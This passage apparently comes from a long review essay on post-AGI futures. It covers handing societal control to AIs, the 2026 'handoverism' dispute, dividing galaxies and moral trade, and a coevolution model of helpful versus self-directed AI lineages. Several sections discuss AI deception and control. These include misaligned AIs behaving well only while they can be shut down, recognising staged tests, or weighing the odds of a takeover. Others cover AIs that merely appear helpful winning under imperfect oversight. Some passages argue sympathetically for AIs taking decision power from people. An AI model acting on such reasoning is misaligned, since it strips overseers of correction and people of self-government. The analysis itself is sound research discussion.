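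- Testing: they have made good decisions at low stakes, such as running a company, and people have spent a period making high-stakes decisions in consultation with them.

Adelstein expects that even a gradual handoff would include moments for checking these conditions, because somebody would eventually have to decide whether to give AIs control of the legal system.

One reader of Forethought's newsletter sees a conflict between the first two conditions. If human values differ greatly from moral truth, an AI aligned with human values would have no reason to endorse the truth, and an AI that did endorse it would seem misaligned. Adelstein's alignment condition rules out only hidden aims, so an AI could meet it while openly disagreeing with people. But the people inspecting the AI would have to decide whether it disagreed because it had discovered a moral truth or because it was defective.

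### Checking judgement better than one's own

To make that decision, people would need to judge moral reasoning that is better than their own, on questions that philosophers disagree about. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, Bentham's Bulldog gives about a 60% chance that the world could in principle build AIs that find the right answers to important moral questions. He describes two main ways to do this.

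One proposal is a ladder, in which each generation of AIs grades the next and trains it to be slightly better at philosophy. Human philosophers would grade and train the first generation. They could train it to be better than they are because people can often recognise better philosophy than they can produce. For example, a reader can see that Parfit does philosophy well without being able to match him. The graders would judge the quality of the reasoning, not whether they liked the conclusion. Developers could build several ladders and trust the answers that all of them reached.

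Errors could accumulate from one generation to the next. If each generation had an independent 90% chance of grading the next one correctly, ten in a row would all succeed only about 35% of the time. In a Forethought podcast, Moorhouse doubted that such repeated self-evaluation would work well enough. He and Adelstein also discussed the danger that graders would reject answers that seemed weird to humans, which could leave the AIs stuck with mediocre values. Agreement between ladders would be weaker evidence if the AIs had learned from similar data and shared the same blind spots. Adelstein adds that there might be no single endpoint, if an ideal follower of Kant and an ideal utilitarian would reason equally well and never agree.

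In the other plan, proposed by Carl Shulman, developers would train several superintelligences to reason in different ways, for example by giving more or less weight to intuition or to simplicity. They would test them on questions with checkable answers, in mathematics, science and forecasting, and then put moral questions to whichever did best. Nobody would have to grade moral reasoning, but the plan assumes that the ways of reasoning that work on checkable questions also work on moral ones. Adelstein concedes that they might not, because getting morality right may require starting with the right intuitions. An AI that has never felt pain might lack some of those intuitions, although it could learn them from human writing or, he suggests, people could build conscious AIs for the purpose.

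As a more modest fallback, he thinks AIs somewhat better at philosophy than the best humans would make more sensible decisions than people do, though they would probably still miss most of the possible value. He rates current models' philosophy above that of most undergraduates and below that of doctoral students, and he would be surprised if later models could not reach that level. If he is right, this supports the premise about judgement but not his hope of an optimal world.

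### From running a company to dividing galaxies

The testing condition assumes that good conduct at low stakes predicts good conduct at high stakes. If an AI ran a company, people could judge within a few years how well it had done from the company's accounts, its customers and any court cases. But running a company would never require the AI to decide how many beings should exist, or whether a trillion brief lives are better than a billion long ones, so it could make excellent business decisions for decades and still be wrong about both questions.

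An AI's motives might be even harder to test. As long as people can switch an AI off, one with bad aims has much the same reason to behave well as one with good aims. They would behave differently once nobody could stop them, but a test that gave an AI that much power would be too dangerous to run. If people only pretended to give it the power, it might realise. Even without deception, today's models can have consistent preferences in one setting that have no effect on their work in another.

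Adelstein thinks that in 500 years people will either know they have solved alignment or be dead, because a hostile superintelligence would probably have acted by then. Five centuries of peace would be good evidence that the AIs were not hostile, but much weaker evidence about what they would do with an empty galaxy. The period of consultation might be more informative, since people could see what the AIs recommended on large moral questions, and why, before acting on their advice.

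### If there are no moral facts

If there are no moral facts, the only standard present human values can fail to meet is what people would want after ideal reflection. Someone who does not care about that standard may feel that present values lack nothing.

Adelstein's answer is the parliament of theories. To allocate the seats, the AIs would have to know what billions of people would conclude after reflection, and one newsletter reader doubts that anyone has the data. He says people keep giving him wrong explanations of why he voted for Brexit, and he does not see how a superintelligence could infer his values from that vote. A superintelligence could interview him, but it would still need a rule for which kind of reflection counts, and people disagree about that too. Whoever chose the rule would influence the result before the AIs had decided anything. The AIs would also need a common scale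 for comparing what different theories have at stake, and the plausible scales can rank the same two policies differently.

Reflection might also make people's values more consistent than they want them to be. Someone might accept a few contradictions in their moral beliefs if the only consistent alternative were the repugnant conclusion. Adelstein replies that if rationality requires consistency, people should want it, and if it doesn't, AIs that are good at philosophy won't insist on it. This reply works only if the AIs judge correctly how much consistency matters. Training that rewards well-constructed theories could make them overvalue it.

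People would also need to distinguish between an AI that had discovered objective value and one that merely approved of its own conclusions. Adelstein says they should check that the AI is good at philosophy and then ask it, so his method depends on that check being reliable.

### Self-government

A benevolent AI could deprive people of a say, as a benevolent dictator does. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) imagines people living in comfort while an AI decides where their civilisation is going. She asks what democracy would mean in such a world, and when most of humanity would have agreed to it. The philosopher Shannon Vallor (2023) told the US Senate that self-governance is among the most important human capabilities. If she is right, people could lose something by giving it up even if every decision improved.

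Adelstein finds it plausible that democratic participation matters only because it leads to good decisions. He points out that most people accept that children cannot vote and that experts can choose which cancer treatments to develop without consulting the public. But children grow up and get the vote, and voters can dismiss the politicians who appoint the experts. His comparison with representative democracy is also weak unless people can dismiss the AIs. He suggests that an early handoff should include a legal way for humans to take power back, but if AIs controlled the courts and the infrastructure, humans would need their cooperation to use it.

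He also argues that refusing a handoff would exclude far more beings than it would protect. If nearly all future minds are digital, humans can stay in charge only by denying those minds equal political rights. He cites an estimate by Bostrom that there could be a quadrillion digital minds for every human, and concludes that a handoff could benefit billions of beings for each human who lost influence. This is a strong reason to protect digital minds but a weaker reason to put AIs in charge, because laws might protect those minds without giving them a majority, and rule by a few wise AIs would also leave most digital minds without a say. Someone who thinks self-government is a right that benefits to others cannot outweigh would also be unpersuaded, however many beings benefited.

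Giving AIs the vote would also let companies and governments manufacture voters. Adelstein would require AIs from rival developers to agree on any plan, with investigators watching for collusion, or have an international project build the AIs that take power. He also says that AIs controlled by a company would not count as virtuous, so he would not hand power to them. A newsletter reader replies that virtue at the time of the handoff is not enough, because anyone who later gained the ability to rewrite the AIs would control every institution at once.

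Humans could instead listen to AI advice but keep the final decision. Adelstein compares this to giving a beginner a veto over the moves of the chess champion Magnus Carlsen. He also expects people to ignore the advice that matters most, such as advice to take wild animal suffering seriously.

A veto could still be useful, because people would use it mainly on the recommendations that shocked them, which would include the AI's worst mistakes as well as its best insights. Suppose nine out of ten shocking recommendations are right, but a wrong one does 20 times as much harm as a right one does good. Following all ten would do more harm than good, so people would be better off blocking them all.

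Other readers of the newsletter disagree about how much people would lose. One separates control over one's own life from control over society. Most people have almost no political power now, he says, and they might live more freely under a benevolent "Emperor Claudius". But although they could each choose a career and a partner, they could never decide together whether humanity should settle the stars. Another reader quotes the Chinese philosopher Zhuangzi on the marsh pheasant, which walks ten steps for each peck of food but would not want to live in a cage, even if its keeper treated it like a king.

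### A future that people would find alien

The AIs might find the moral truth and act on it, and people might hate the result. Adelstein accepts that the best future would probably look bizarre to us. One of his replies is that humans could keep the solar system and other nearby resources while AIs decided what to do with the rest.

He also argues that values will change enormously whatever people do. Preventing this would require locking in one set of values permanently, as if the ancient Egyptians had forced theirs on every later society. Without such a lock-in, he expects a drift towards whichever values spread most efficiently, and these need not be good by anybody's standards. But people might care about how their values change as well as how far. Egyptians who became Christians or Muslims took part in the change, and their descendants regarded the new values as their own. After a handoff,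 AIs could reach moral conclusions that no human had ever held and act on them while people still objected.

Adelstein's most ambitious reply is that people have reason to want whatever they would want if they were wiser. If a drink contains poison, someone who wants to drink it has a reason not to, even if they don't know about the poison. Another newsletter reader posted an AI-written critique of the essay, which included a good objection to this argument. Learning about the poison does not change what the drinker ultimately wants, which is to stay alive. Moral reflection might change a person's ultimate aims, and it is less clear why they should pursue those new aims before they have them. Moral realists can answer that some aims are worth having whether or not anyone wants them. Adelstein expects most people who believe in moral facts to care about them, so he thinks few would face this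 conflict.

He predicts that people would probably refuse to create a vast population of barely good lives, even if they learned that they ought to. They would have the same reason not to give power to AIs that might create one. He replies that people already hand the future to later generations whose values they do not fully share, and that a chief executive may step aside for a more competent successor. Rival groups might also agree to let AIs decide because each expects the AIs to conclude that it is right, but most of the groups would have to be mistaken about this.

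### The public dispute of November 2026

The idea reached a wider audience in late 2026, under the names "handover" and "handoverism". In an October lecture at Harvard, Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, argued against what he called the AI industry's "silent consensus" that machines will replace humans as the force directing society. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects "Silent Consensus" That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he said people share this view because they think the change is inevitable, not because they agree it is good. OpenAI published a version of the lecture, *The Silent Consensus* (2026), as Ball's personal view.

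Alexandr Wang published his post against a "handover" on 22 November. Earlier that month, Sam Altman said that offering people a cure for cancer in return for all their agency and control was "a terrible sales pitch", The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026) reported.

Three days after Wang's post, Mills published the Axios report on support for a handover among some Anthropic employees, citing people familiar with internal discussions. Supporters compare a handover to self-driving cars, saying people have good reason to drive less once the cars are clearly safer. Mills also described an old Anthropic slide, revealed in a lawsuit, that contained the phrase "utopia ruled by god in a box". She quoted Dario Amodei as saying in February that people would want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases", but noted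 that he had also said people would want to stay in charge in many cases, even if they made worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson told her that Amodei had often argued publicly for human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

In his denial the same day, Amodei said that reports like this confused letting AI govern society with letting it complete particular tasks. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* that he called AI governance "a terrible idea" but had a "mixed" view of AI that drives cars, designs cancer drugs or writes software without help. He thought AI that builds its own successors might need limits, and that some uses might have to slow down so people could adapt to losing their jobs. He also accused some rival chief executives of repeating slogans about human control without changing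 their products. Axios stood by its report. Castro observed that the executives may disagree less in practice than their rhetoric suggests, since Altman had also called a gradual handover a "terrible idea".

The distinction between governing and doing tasks is clear for a self-driving car but less clear for an AI that allocates a country's health budget, because that task also determines who gets treatment. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose their influence over society through many small steps of this kind, without anyone planning it. Amodei's insistence on legitimate democratic processes also allows some handoffs. Voters might elect an AI, a possibility Adelstein and Moorhouse discussed on their podcast as "President Claude". To preserve self-determination, voters would also have to be able to remove it.

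Commentators disagreed about whether to believe Amodei's denial that he supports a handover. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argues that support for a handover can reasonably be inferred from his writing and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, says the denial matches Amodei's other public statements. Lovely (2026), in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, objects that nobody voted for the attempt to build AI that replaces people, so promising democratic control of the result comes too late.

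Mowshowitz dislikes a handover but thinks its critics have no stable alternative except not building superintelligence. The computer scientist Boaz Barak wants people to stay in control by using AI to monitor AI and by keeping well-behaved systems ahead of dangerous ones. Mowshowitz replies that this would require a cap on the speed of progress, and that Barak does not know a good way to set or enforce one.

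## Dividing the universe between people and AIs with different values

Whether humans or AIs end up making the decisions, they will probably disagree about how to use distant galaxies. They may not have to settle the disagreement if they can divide the galaxies among themselves. The result would depend on who gets what at the start and whether the owners can trade afterwards.

### Rules for a first division

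MacAskill expects the default rule to be "seizers keepers", under which the first country or company to reach a resource would hold it indefinitely. Forethought warns that this could squander almost all the potential value. The table compares this rule with four others.

| Rule | Who gains | Who might call it a disaster |
|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | Whoever launches the fastest probes earliest | Egalitarians, and anyone whose values the winners reject |
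| Equal shares | People who would otherwise get nothing | Holders of the total view, if most owners leave their shares idle |
| Auction | The rich, and people who want galaxies more than anything on Earth | Egalitarians, and moral minorities with little money |
| Common ownership | Countries without space programmes, and whoever controls the vote | Minorities whose best use of a galaxy the majority would forbid |
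| Leaving most of space untouched | People who value wilderness or mainly want to prevent suffering | Holders of the total view, who would see nearly all the possible value lost |

If eight billion people shared 20 billion galaxies equally, each would get two and a half. But somebody would have to decide whether future generations and digital minds also get shares. If they do, people could multiply their claims by copying themselves. One reader raised this problem in the comments on *Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality*, and the author replied that the law could treat all the copies as one owner. Lawmakers would then have to decide how different a copy must become before it counts as a separate person.

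Galaxies might be cheap at auction. If bidders offered all the world's present wealth, about $400 trillion, the average price would be $20,000 per galaxy. Many people could afford one at that price, but a billionaire could afford 50,000.

Equal shares could still end up concentrated among the rich if owners were free to sell them. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario published as a recommendation rather than a prediction, lets people trade their claims on galaxies for assets on Earth. *Contra AI 2040* objects that the rich would buy up the claims, as happened after the Soviet Union collapsed, when ordinary Russians sold their shares in state companies cheaply and a few people gained control. People who sold their galaxies might still be rich by today's standards. But if resources determine how long a mind can keep running, the owner of a thousand galaxies could live about a thousand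 times as long as the owner of one.

The author would therefore ban people from selling their shares, or hand out most of the galaxies later, in stages. Under a ban, people who want nothing from distant space also couldn't trade their claims for something they value. The author accepts this drawback, pointing out that the law already forbids people to sell themselves into slavery.

The Prindle Institute (2024) suggests a form of common ownership in which an international body could share the income from space mining with poorer countries, as the International Seabed Authority aims to do for mining in international waters. But sharing income is easier than agreeing on how space should be used. For example, the Navajo strongly oppose leaving human remains on the Moon, and no division of the profits would satisfy both them and the companies that want to take remains there.

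*Liberalism Forever* (2026) argues against inventing radical new institutions for the far future. It proposes that markets allocate most goods and that democratic governments fund public goods and redistribute wealth peacefully.

All these rules assume that a superintelligence would respect property. *On Owning Galaxies* attributes this assumption to a lack of imagination, and Yudkowsky, quoted in *Dos Capital*, compares it to waving a written claim of ownership at the sea. A commenter on *On Owning Galaxies* replies that an AI might follow its developer's specification, which could preserve property rights. The objection to the assumption is strongest for an AI that does not care what people want. A safe AI would probably honour property claims if the people it answers to had agreed on them.

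### What the Outer Space Treaty settles

The main law on the subject is the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which forbids countries from appropriating any part of space by claiming sovereignty, by using or occupying it, or by any other means. Countries must use space for the benefit of all countries and allow free access to all areas of celestial bodies. They are also responsible for their companies' activities in space, which need a government's authorisation and continuing supervision.

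The treaty does not specify how to share the benefits or whether a company can own what it extracts. Luxembourg passed a law in 2017 allowing companies to extract space resources, and the United Arab Emirates followed in 2020, but there is no international consensus, according to the trade site New Space Economy.

Under another clause, objects in space still belong to their owners, including objects built on a celestial body. This could matter a great deal once machines can dismantle planets. A company whose machines had turned a whole planet into solar collectors could argue that it owned every collector, even though nobody had ever owned the planet.

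Any country can also leave the treaty with a year's notice, which is very short compared with a voyage of millions of years. MacAskill proposes adding a clause to new space laws that would make travel beyond the solar system, or ownership of anything there, conditional on international agreement. He thinks the clause might meet little resistance now, while hardly anyone expects to make the journey soon. 80,000 Hours' *Space governance* also favours deciding in advance how to allocate property, since delaying settlement for long might require more cooperation than governments can manage.

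### Trade between moral views

The parties could change a first division later by trading. *Moral Trade* (Ord, 2015) describes two friends, Victoria and Paul. Victoria is a vegetarian who cares deeply about animals, and Paul eats meat but gives a tenth of his income to the poor. They agree that he will stop eating meat if she gives 1% of her income to fight poverty. Each makes a small sacrifice and thinks the world is better for it.

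People can trade even on an issue where they directly oppose each other. Suppose Rebecca is about to give $1,000 to a campaign for gun rights and Christopher $1,000 to a campaign for gun control. If the donations would cancel out, both should prefer to give the $2,000 to Oxfam, a charity they both like. The deal can work even if each thinks their own campaign is twice as effective as the other. Each then thinks the two donations together are worth as much as a single $500 donation to their own side, so giving $2,000 to Oxfam is better if a dollar there does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar given to their own campaign.

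Ord defines moral trade as trade made possible by differences in the parties' moral views. Nobody has to accept a deal they consider worse than no deal. The initial division of resources therefore still matters, because it determines what each side has if they make no deal.

The main obstacle is trust. Victoria has to believe that Paul has given up meat and that he would not have done so anyway. Forethought expects superintelligence to make contracts much easier to enforce and good trades much easier to find. Superintelligence might also be able to predict what people would have done without a deal, though they would have to trust its predictions.

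Ord doubts that moral trade could ever produce gains as large as ordinary trade. His examples come from present-day life, where people mostly want things for themselves. But few owners of a distant galaxy would ever visit it, so most of its value to them would be the satisfaction of knowing it was used in a way they approve of.

### The Milky Way for one group and the rest for another

Forethought gives an example of how large these gains could be. In it, most people in a society hold common-sense views and would be content with a common-sense utopia in the Milky Way. A minority are total utilitarians, who want as much wellbeing as possible and do not care where it is. The majority take the Milky Way and leave every other galaxy to the minority.

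For example, suppose the majority start with 99% of every reachable galaxy and the minority with 1%, and the majority want nothing outside the Milky Way. The minority trade their 1% of the Milky Way for the majority's 99% of every other galaxy. The majority then have all of what they want, up from 99%, and the minority's share of the reachable galaxies rises from 1% to all but one in 20 billion, almost a hundred times what they had.

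Views that are easy to satisfy therefore take few resources to include. If a thousand groups each wanted their own galaxy, together they would use only one 20-millionth of the reachable galaxies.

The deal works only if the majority doesn't mind what happens elsewhere. If they thought galaxies of happiness machines were an abomination, they would want to prevent them at any distance. People outside the deal could also object. Someone who wants distant space left empty would see the trade as a catastrophe, even though both parties are pleased with it. Ord acknowledges that moral trade can make the world worse by the standards of people who take no part in it, but he expects this harm to outweigh the benefits only if few moral views are represented in the trading.

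### Humans near home, AIs further out

Adelstein suggests that the same division could work between humans and AIs, with humans keeping nearby space. MacAskill thinks that even an AI that took over, if it cared somewhat about people, might leave them a flourishing, self-governing society on Earth and use only what lies beyond the solar system.

Whether an AI would accept a bargain depends on its attitude to risk. In an interview with Wiblin, MacAskill imagines an early, misaligned AI that has a 50% chance of seizing a world economy worth a quadrillion dollars. If it valued every extra dollar equally, only an offer of more than $500 trillion would persuade it not to try. An AI that strongly preferred a safe, modest income to a gamble might settle for far less, so he proposes training AIs to be averse to risk.

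Distant galaxies would give people much more to offer an AI. If humans kept only the Milky Way, even an AI with a linear view would do better to accept the other galaxies than to attempt a takeover, unless its chance of success was above 99.999999995%. This assumes that the AI trusts people to keep their word and that a failed takeover would leave it with nothing.

Such a deal could be terrible for humans whose own views are linear. If the AI used its galaxies for something worthless, humanity would have given up nearly all the possible value, and the outcome would be much like Nesov's permanent disempowerment. People could ask for conditions on how the AI used its share, as well as for a share of their own. For example, an AI that wanted to prove theorems might agree to use minds that enjoyed mathematics, if they needed only slightly more resources than minds that felt nothing.

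### When both sides want the same matter

Trade is much less useful between two linear views, because neither side has galaxies that it hardly values. If two such groups each own half the galaxies and do not trade, each gets half the value it could get from all of them. They could agree to use every galaxy in a way that gives a fraction *h* of the maximum value on both views. Each group gains only if *h* is more than one half, and even a perfect compromise would only double what it gets. A hundred groups with equal shares could each gain up to a hundredfold, but to come close to that they would have to find one use that was nearly the best on all hundred views.

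Some uses of resources serve two views at once. Hedonists want bliss and some objective-list theorists mainly want wisdom, so they might agree to create beings that are both very happy and very wise. But if a happiness machine produces as much pleasure as one of these beings with a thousandth of the energy, the compromise gives hedonists only 0.1% of the pleasure they could get from the same resources, and they would do better to keep their own half of the resources and use it for happiness machines.

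Similar views can be especially hard to reconcile. Forethought imagines two people who both think worship matters most but worship different gods. No act of worship can be exclusively for both gods, so each person might gain more by trading with an environmentalist than with the other worshipper.

If the correct moral view is linear, the future's value depends heavily on how much its supporters own before any trade. Forethought guesses that altruists are about ten times as common among people with roughly linear preferences of any kind as they are in the whole population. If one person in a thousand is an altruist, altruists would be about 1% of the people competing for distant galaxies, and with equal wealth they might end up with about 1% of those galaxies.

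If all altruists have linear preferences, Forethought's guess implies that only a tenth of people do. That share could grow, since very rich people who already have everything they want nearby might start to want copies of themselves or galaxy-sized monuments, and reflection might lead others to linear moral views. If everyone had linear preferences, altruists' share of the competition for galaxies would be no larger than their share of the population. Altruists also disagree with one another, so those with the correct view might control much less than 1%. Even on Forethought's guess, altruists could expect more than half the galaxies only if they made up more than one in 20 people and all agreed.

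### Paying for what everyone values a little

People with linear preferences can still gain much by acting together to create something they all value a little. Forethought gives an example in which a million people each own a distant galaxy. Each person values a galaxy full of copies of themselves a thousand times as much as a galaxy full of something everyone approves of, such as happy civilisations. If they all choose happy civilisations over copies, each person gives up one galaxy worth 1,000 units to them and gets a million galaxies worth 1 unit each, which is a thousand times better by their own standards.

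This does not require any single use to be nearly the best on a million different views. But people would still be tempted to let others contribute in their place, and advanced technology could make this problem worse. If people expected to be asked to contribute, they could alter their own minds to stop caring about happy civilisations, so that nobody would bother to ask them. If everyone did this, there would be no contributions.

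People might also pay for goods that serve a narrower group, such as their own nation. Suppose a nationalist values spending on their nation 100 times as much as spending on a good that all humanity shares. A pact with a billion compatriots to fund the nation would then be worth ten times as much to them as a pact with ten billion people worldwide to fund the shared good.

ECL, the theory of cooperation between distant minds that reason alike, may offer another way to prevent free-riding. Someone's choice to contribute to the shared good or hold back is evidence that similar minds in other civilisations are choosing the same, so they cannot expect to keep their own galaxy and still benefit from the others' generosity. Even a dictator with nobody on Earth to trade with would have this reason to contribute. The reason applies only to agents who treat their own choices as evidence about distant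 strangers, which is a disputed position in decision theory, and who think that enough of those strangers share some of their values.

### Threats

The possibility of trade also gives people a reason to do things that others object to. Ord points out that someone who thinks animals do not matter might start eating meat in the hope that others will pay them to stop. If Bob cares about animals and Alice does not, she can even threaten to mistreat large numbers of them unless he hands over some of his resources. Whether he gives in or refuses, he will probably think the world is worse than it would have been without her.

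Carrying out even a few threats could cancel the gains from trade, because suffering may matter more than happiness or take fewer resources to produce. Suppose 99% of resources go to good uses and 1% to carrying out threats. If each unit spent on threats does 100 times as much harm as a unit spent well does good, the harm slightly outweighs the good. Even if every threat succeeded and none had to be carried out, people with good values could lose most of what they owned, because they may be less willing to make threats.

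Forethought combines these points to judge, for different moral views, whether trade would lead to a mostly-great future. The middle column assumes that carrying out threats takes up a small but meaningful share of resources.

| If the correct view has | Some threats carried out | No threats carried out |
|---|---|---|
| A ceiling, with good and bad summed together and similar weight on each | Likely | Likely |
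| A ceiling, with good and bad summed together and much more weight on bad | Unlikely | Likely |
| A ceiling, with good and bad summed separately | Unlikely, and total value is probably zero or negative | Likely |
| No ceiling, with similar weight on good and bad | Unlikely, unless other views favour the same uses | Unlikely, with the same exception |
| No ceiling, with much more weight on bad | Unlikely | Unlikely |

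Preventing threats changes the answer on two kinds of view and reduces the damage on most others. The "likely" in the third row is probably too optimistic, because on that kind of view a single bad star system can cancel half the value, and cruelty or neglect could cause that much suffering without any threats.

Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* proposes requiring every craft that leaves the solar system to carry a superintelligence that enforces a few universal rules. The superintelligence would protect property and prevent anyone from creating astronomical amounts of suffering. Enforcement would have to be nearly perfect, because nobody could punish a crime in a distant galaxy afterwards. It would also require a precise definition of what to prevent. One reader of *AI 2040* notes that its plan for space calls torture and slavery hard to define and suggests that a superintelligence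 might have to help.

### Who bargains, by what rules and when

Concentrated power makes it less likely that anyone with the correct view takes part in the bargaining. If one person in a thousand would come to hold that view, ten rulers chosen at random would include such a person only about 1% of the time, while 10,000 rulers almost always would. On average, people with the view would control the same share of resources in both cases. But someone with a small share can trade for a great deal if other owners have little use for distant galaxies, so having the view represented at all matters more than its average share suggests. A sole ruler has no one to trade with. However, a commenter on a summary of Forethought's proposals worries that competition in a more decentralised world could derail moral progress.

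Spreading power widely does not protect minorities from majority rule. In the Milky Way example, the 99% could vote to ban happiness machines everywhere, even though they wanted nothing from the other galaxies. The ban could prevent nearly everything some utilitarians hoped for. If the utilitarians owned their galaxies outright, or could offer the majority something in return for permission, both groups could get most of what they wanted.

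The timing of a bargain also matters. While people still lack ordinary comforts, many would trade a claim on a distant galaxy for a house. Once they have every comfort, their remaining wants may grow with the resources available, so they might ask for much more in return. An early bargain therefore favours people who already care about distant galaxies, for the same reason that the buyers of Russian shares did well.

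Some bargains are possible only while nobody knows who will win. In an example from Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), the United States and China each have a 50% chance of dominating the future. The winner would control 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1. Both countries care about the logarithm of their resources, so going from 10 units to 100 is worth as much to them as going from 100 to 1,000. The gamble is then only as good as a guaranteed 100 units:

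√(10,000 × 1) = 100

An equal split would guarantee each country 5,000. Both would prefer it as long as neither had more than about a 92% chance of winning. Beyond that point, the favourite would demand a larger share, and if it were certain of winning, it would have no selfish reason to share.

No stronger power could force either country to keep such a promise. Forethought suggests that the two could expand at the same pace and monitor each other, so that each could respond to small violations before its rival gained a decisive lead. They might also build AIs that would enforce the agreement even against the country that made them. Both methods would be largely untested when the countries first had to rely on them.

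## What happens if competition decides

If rivals cannot agree on how to share space, or never try, perhaps nobody will choose what happens to most of it. The galaxies would go to whoever gathered them fastest, so the future would depend on which values help their holders gather resources, whether or not those values are good.

### Small differences in growth

Suppose one group owns 99% of all wealth and its holdings grow at 2% a year. A second group with different values owns 1%, which grows at 2.1% a year. If growth compounds continuously:

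time to catch up = ln 99 / (0.021 − 0.020) ≈ 4,600 years

After another 4,600 years, the second group owns 99% of the world's resources. It has taken nothing from the first group and converted none of its members. The first group is far richer than when it started, but its values now determine the use of only 1% of the total.

Physical limits would probably end this contest early. Growth of 2% a year multiplies wealth by about 10⁴⁰ in 4,600 years, so each of the 10²² reachable star systems would have to support 10¹⁸ economies as large as the first group's original one. If growth rates differ by a full percentage point, however, the faster group catches up in only about 460 years. Selection among values is therefore most worrying when growth rates differ a lot, or when the faster group can take what the slower one already holds.

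One of Forethought's possible explanations for the spread of liberal values, that they suited industrial economies, would be an example of such selection.

In 2004, Bostrom described how competition could eliminate activities that are enjoyable but unproductive. People joke, dance, make art and fall in love, perhaps partly because these activities showed off their ancestors' health and skill. If digital minds could prove their abilities with less effort, such activities would only use up time and resources, and minds that always worked would multiply faster. In another of his scenarios, uploaded people hand more and more of their thinking to specialised programs until nothing conscious is left, though the economy could keep booming. Bostrom presented these scenarios as possibilities, not forecasts.

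### How safe AIs could displace people

People could lose their influence even if every AI follows its instructions. Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well both because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and because these systems cannot run without human work and thought. The second reason is easy to overlook because every society so far has depended on human work and thought.

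In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and about 60% of national income has gone to labour for over a century. People grow, ship and brew coffee because they earn money by doing it, and their customers can afford the coffee because their own work is useful to somebody. If AIs did all this work better and more cheaply, firms that kept human staff, or waited for human approval, would lose customers to firms that did not. Wages would fall, and businesses would have less reason to make what people want.

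A government funded by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to represent its citizens than one funded by taxes on their wages. Companies that profited from automation could spend the money on lobbying and shaping public opinion, while AIs produced more of the culture and even provided companionship. Firms and students might also stop investing in human skills as soon as they expected AIs to take over the work, which would make that happen sooner.

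Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may stay rich but control a shrinking share of the economy, much as in Nesov's permanent disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, AIs outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people struggle to afford necessities.

If every AI obeys its owner, somebody still owns the profits, so the argument better supports the conclusion that most people would lose influence than that everyone would. Kulveit and colleagues reply that AI businesses would be too fast, large and complex for anyone to oversee. Owners who insisted on understanding each decision would lose out to competitors who didn't.

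Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that all the feedback in this story makes the problem worse, whereas people in real societies also fight back. A widespread belief that AI will take people's jobs could lead to mass protest or conflict before the jobs disappear, just as a rumour that a bank is about to fail can cause a run that ruins it. This is a good reason to doubt a smooth decline, but not to expect a good outcome, since conflict can also go badly and strikes stop working once employers no longer need the strikers.

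In a 2025 talk on whether goodness can compete, Carlsmith accepts that humans will eventually be unable to compete as workers, but he distinguishes labour from the values that direct it. When parents hire a guard for their children, the guard does the work but serves what the parents care about. AIs might similarly earn, bargain and fight on people's behalf. Human values could then survive the end of human labour, unless the values themselves were a competitive disadvantage.

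### A model of humans and AIs evolving together

*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) examines when natural selection would keep AIs helpful to people. In its model, AIs belong to lineages, such as families of models that share weights and infrastructure. Each AI either provides a service to humans, which takes a fraction *c* of the resources it could have used to multiply, or uses everything for its own growth. Helpful behaviour counts as "aligned", whatever the AI's motives.

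Helpful lineages might seem bound to lose. But in each round of training and deployment there is a chance *p* of a failure that hits a whole lineage at once, such as a loss of power or a flaw in the shared weights. Humans then restore some of the AIs, and they favour the ones that helped. Helping therefore works like insurance: it slows growth in normal times and speeds recovery after a disaster. If humans always identify the helpers correctly and AIs cannot restore themselves, the lineage that grows fastest in the long run is one in which the helpful share of behaviour is:

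helpful share = *p* / *c* (or 1, if that is smaller)

With a 2% chance of failure and a 10% cost, this share is 20%. It falls if humans make mistakes, and reaches zero when they judge correctly less than about 86% of the time. It also falls as AIs become able to restore themselves, to about 10% if their own capacity is a tenth of what humans provide and almost zero if it is a fifth.

Whether humans survive is a separate matter. In the model, helpful AI activity speeds up human population growth and self-directed activity slows it, and both effects get stronger as AIs outnumber people. Humans can keep growing alongside a vast AI population only if the helpful share is above a threshold:

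required share = (*h* − *g*/*L*) / (*b* + *h*)

Here *b* and *h* measure the benefit and harm of the two kinds of activity, *g* is human population growth without AI, and *L* is the greatest influence AIs can have. If *b* and *h* are both 1 and *g*/*L* is 0.2, the required share is 40%. The AIs in the example above would still help 10% of the time, because that is best for their own growth, while the human population shrank towards zero. This assumes that the AIs could outgrow people without human help. If they could not restore themselves at all, they could not wipe humanity out, because their ability to recover would decline as people disappeared.

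Luck can also affect the outcome. Lo and Zhao ran 1,000 simulations in which a larger human population could restore more AIs. The runs differed only in when failures occurred, and humans came out ahead within ten human generations in 52% of them. In one successful run, five early failures held the AIs back long enough for the human population to grow, which made helping people more worthwhile. In a run with only one early failure, the AIs multiplied too fast and humans declined. The 52% is not a forecast, since the settings were illustrative.

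Human control helps less than one might expect. If people penalise self-directed AIs heavily but judge them imperfectly, AIs that only appear helpful may win. Once the penalties end, real helpfulness can fade quickly. In one example, people have stopped favouring helpful AIs, helping reduces an AI's reproduction by 5% per generation, and there are 50 AI generations to each human one. The ratio of fully helpful to fully self-directed AIs then falls to about 8% of its starting level in one human generation.

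The harm that self-directed AIs do to human population growth is an assumption in the model and isn't derived from any economic mechanism. The model also leaves out AIs that plan ahead. A safe superintelligence could foresee such a trend, warn people and help them stop it, and its developers could copy its values exactly instead of leaving them to evolve. The danger is therefore greatest where many developers compete and any developer that was careful alone would be at too great a disadvantage.

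### Burning resources for speed

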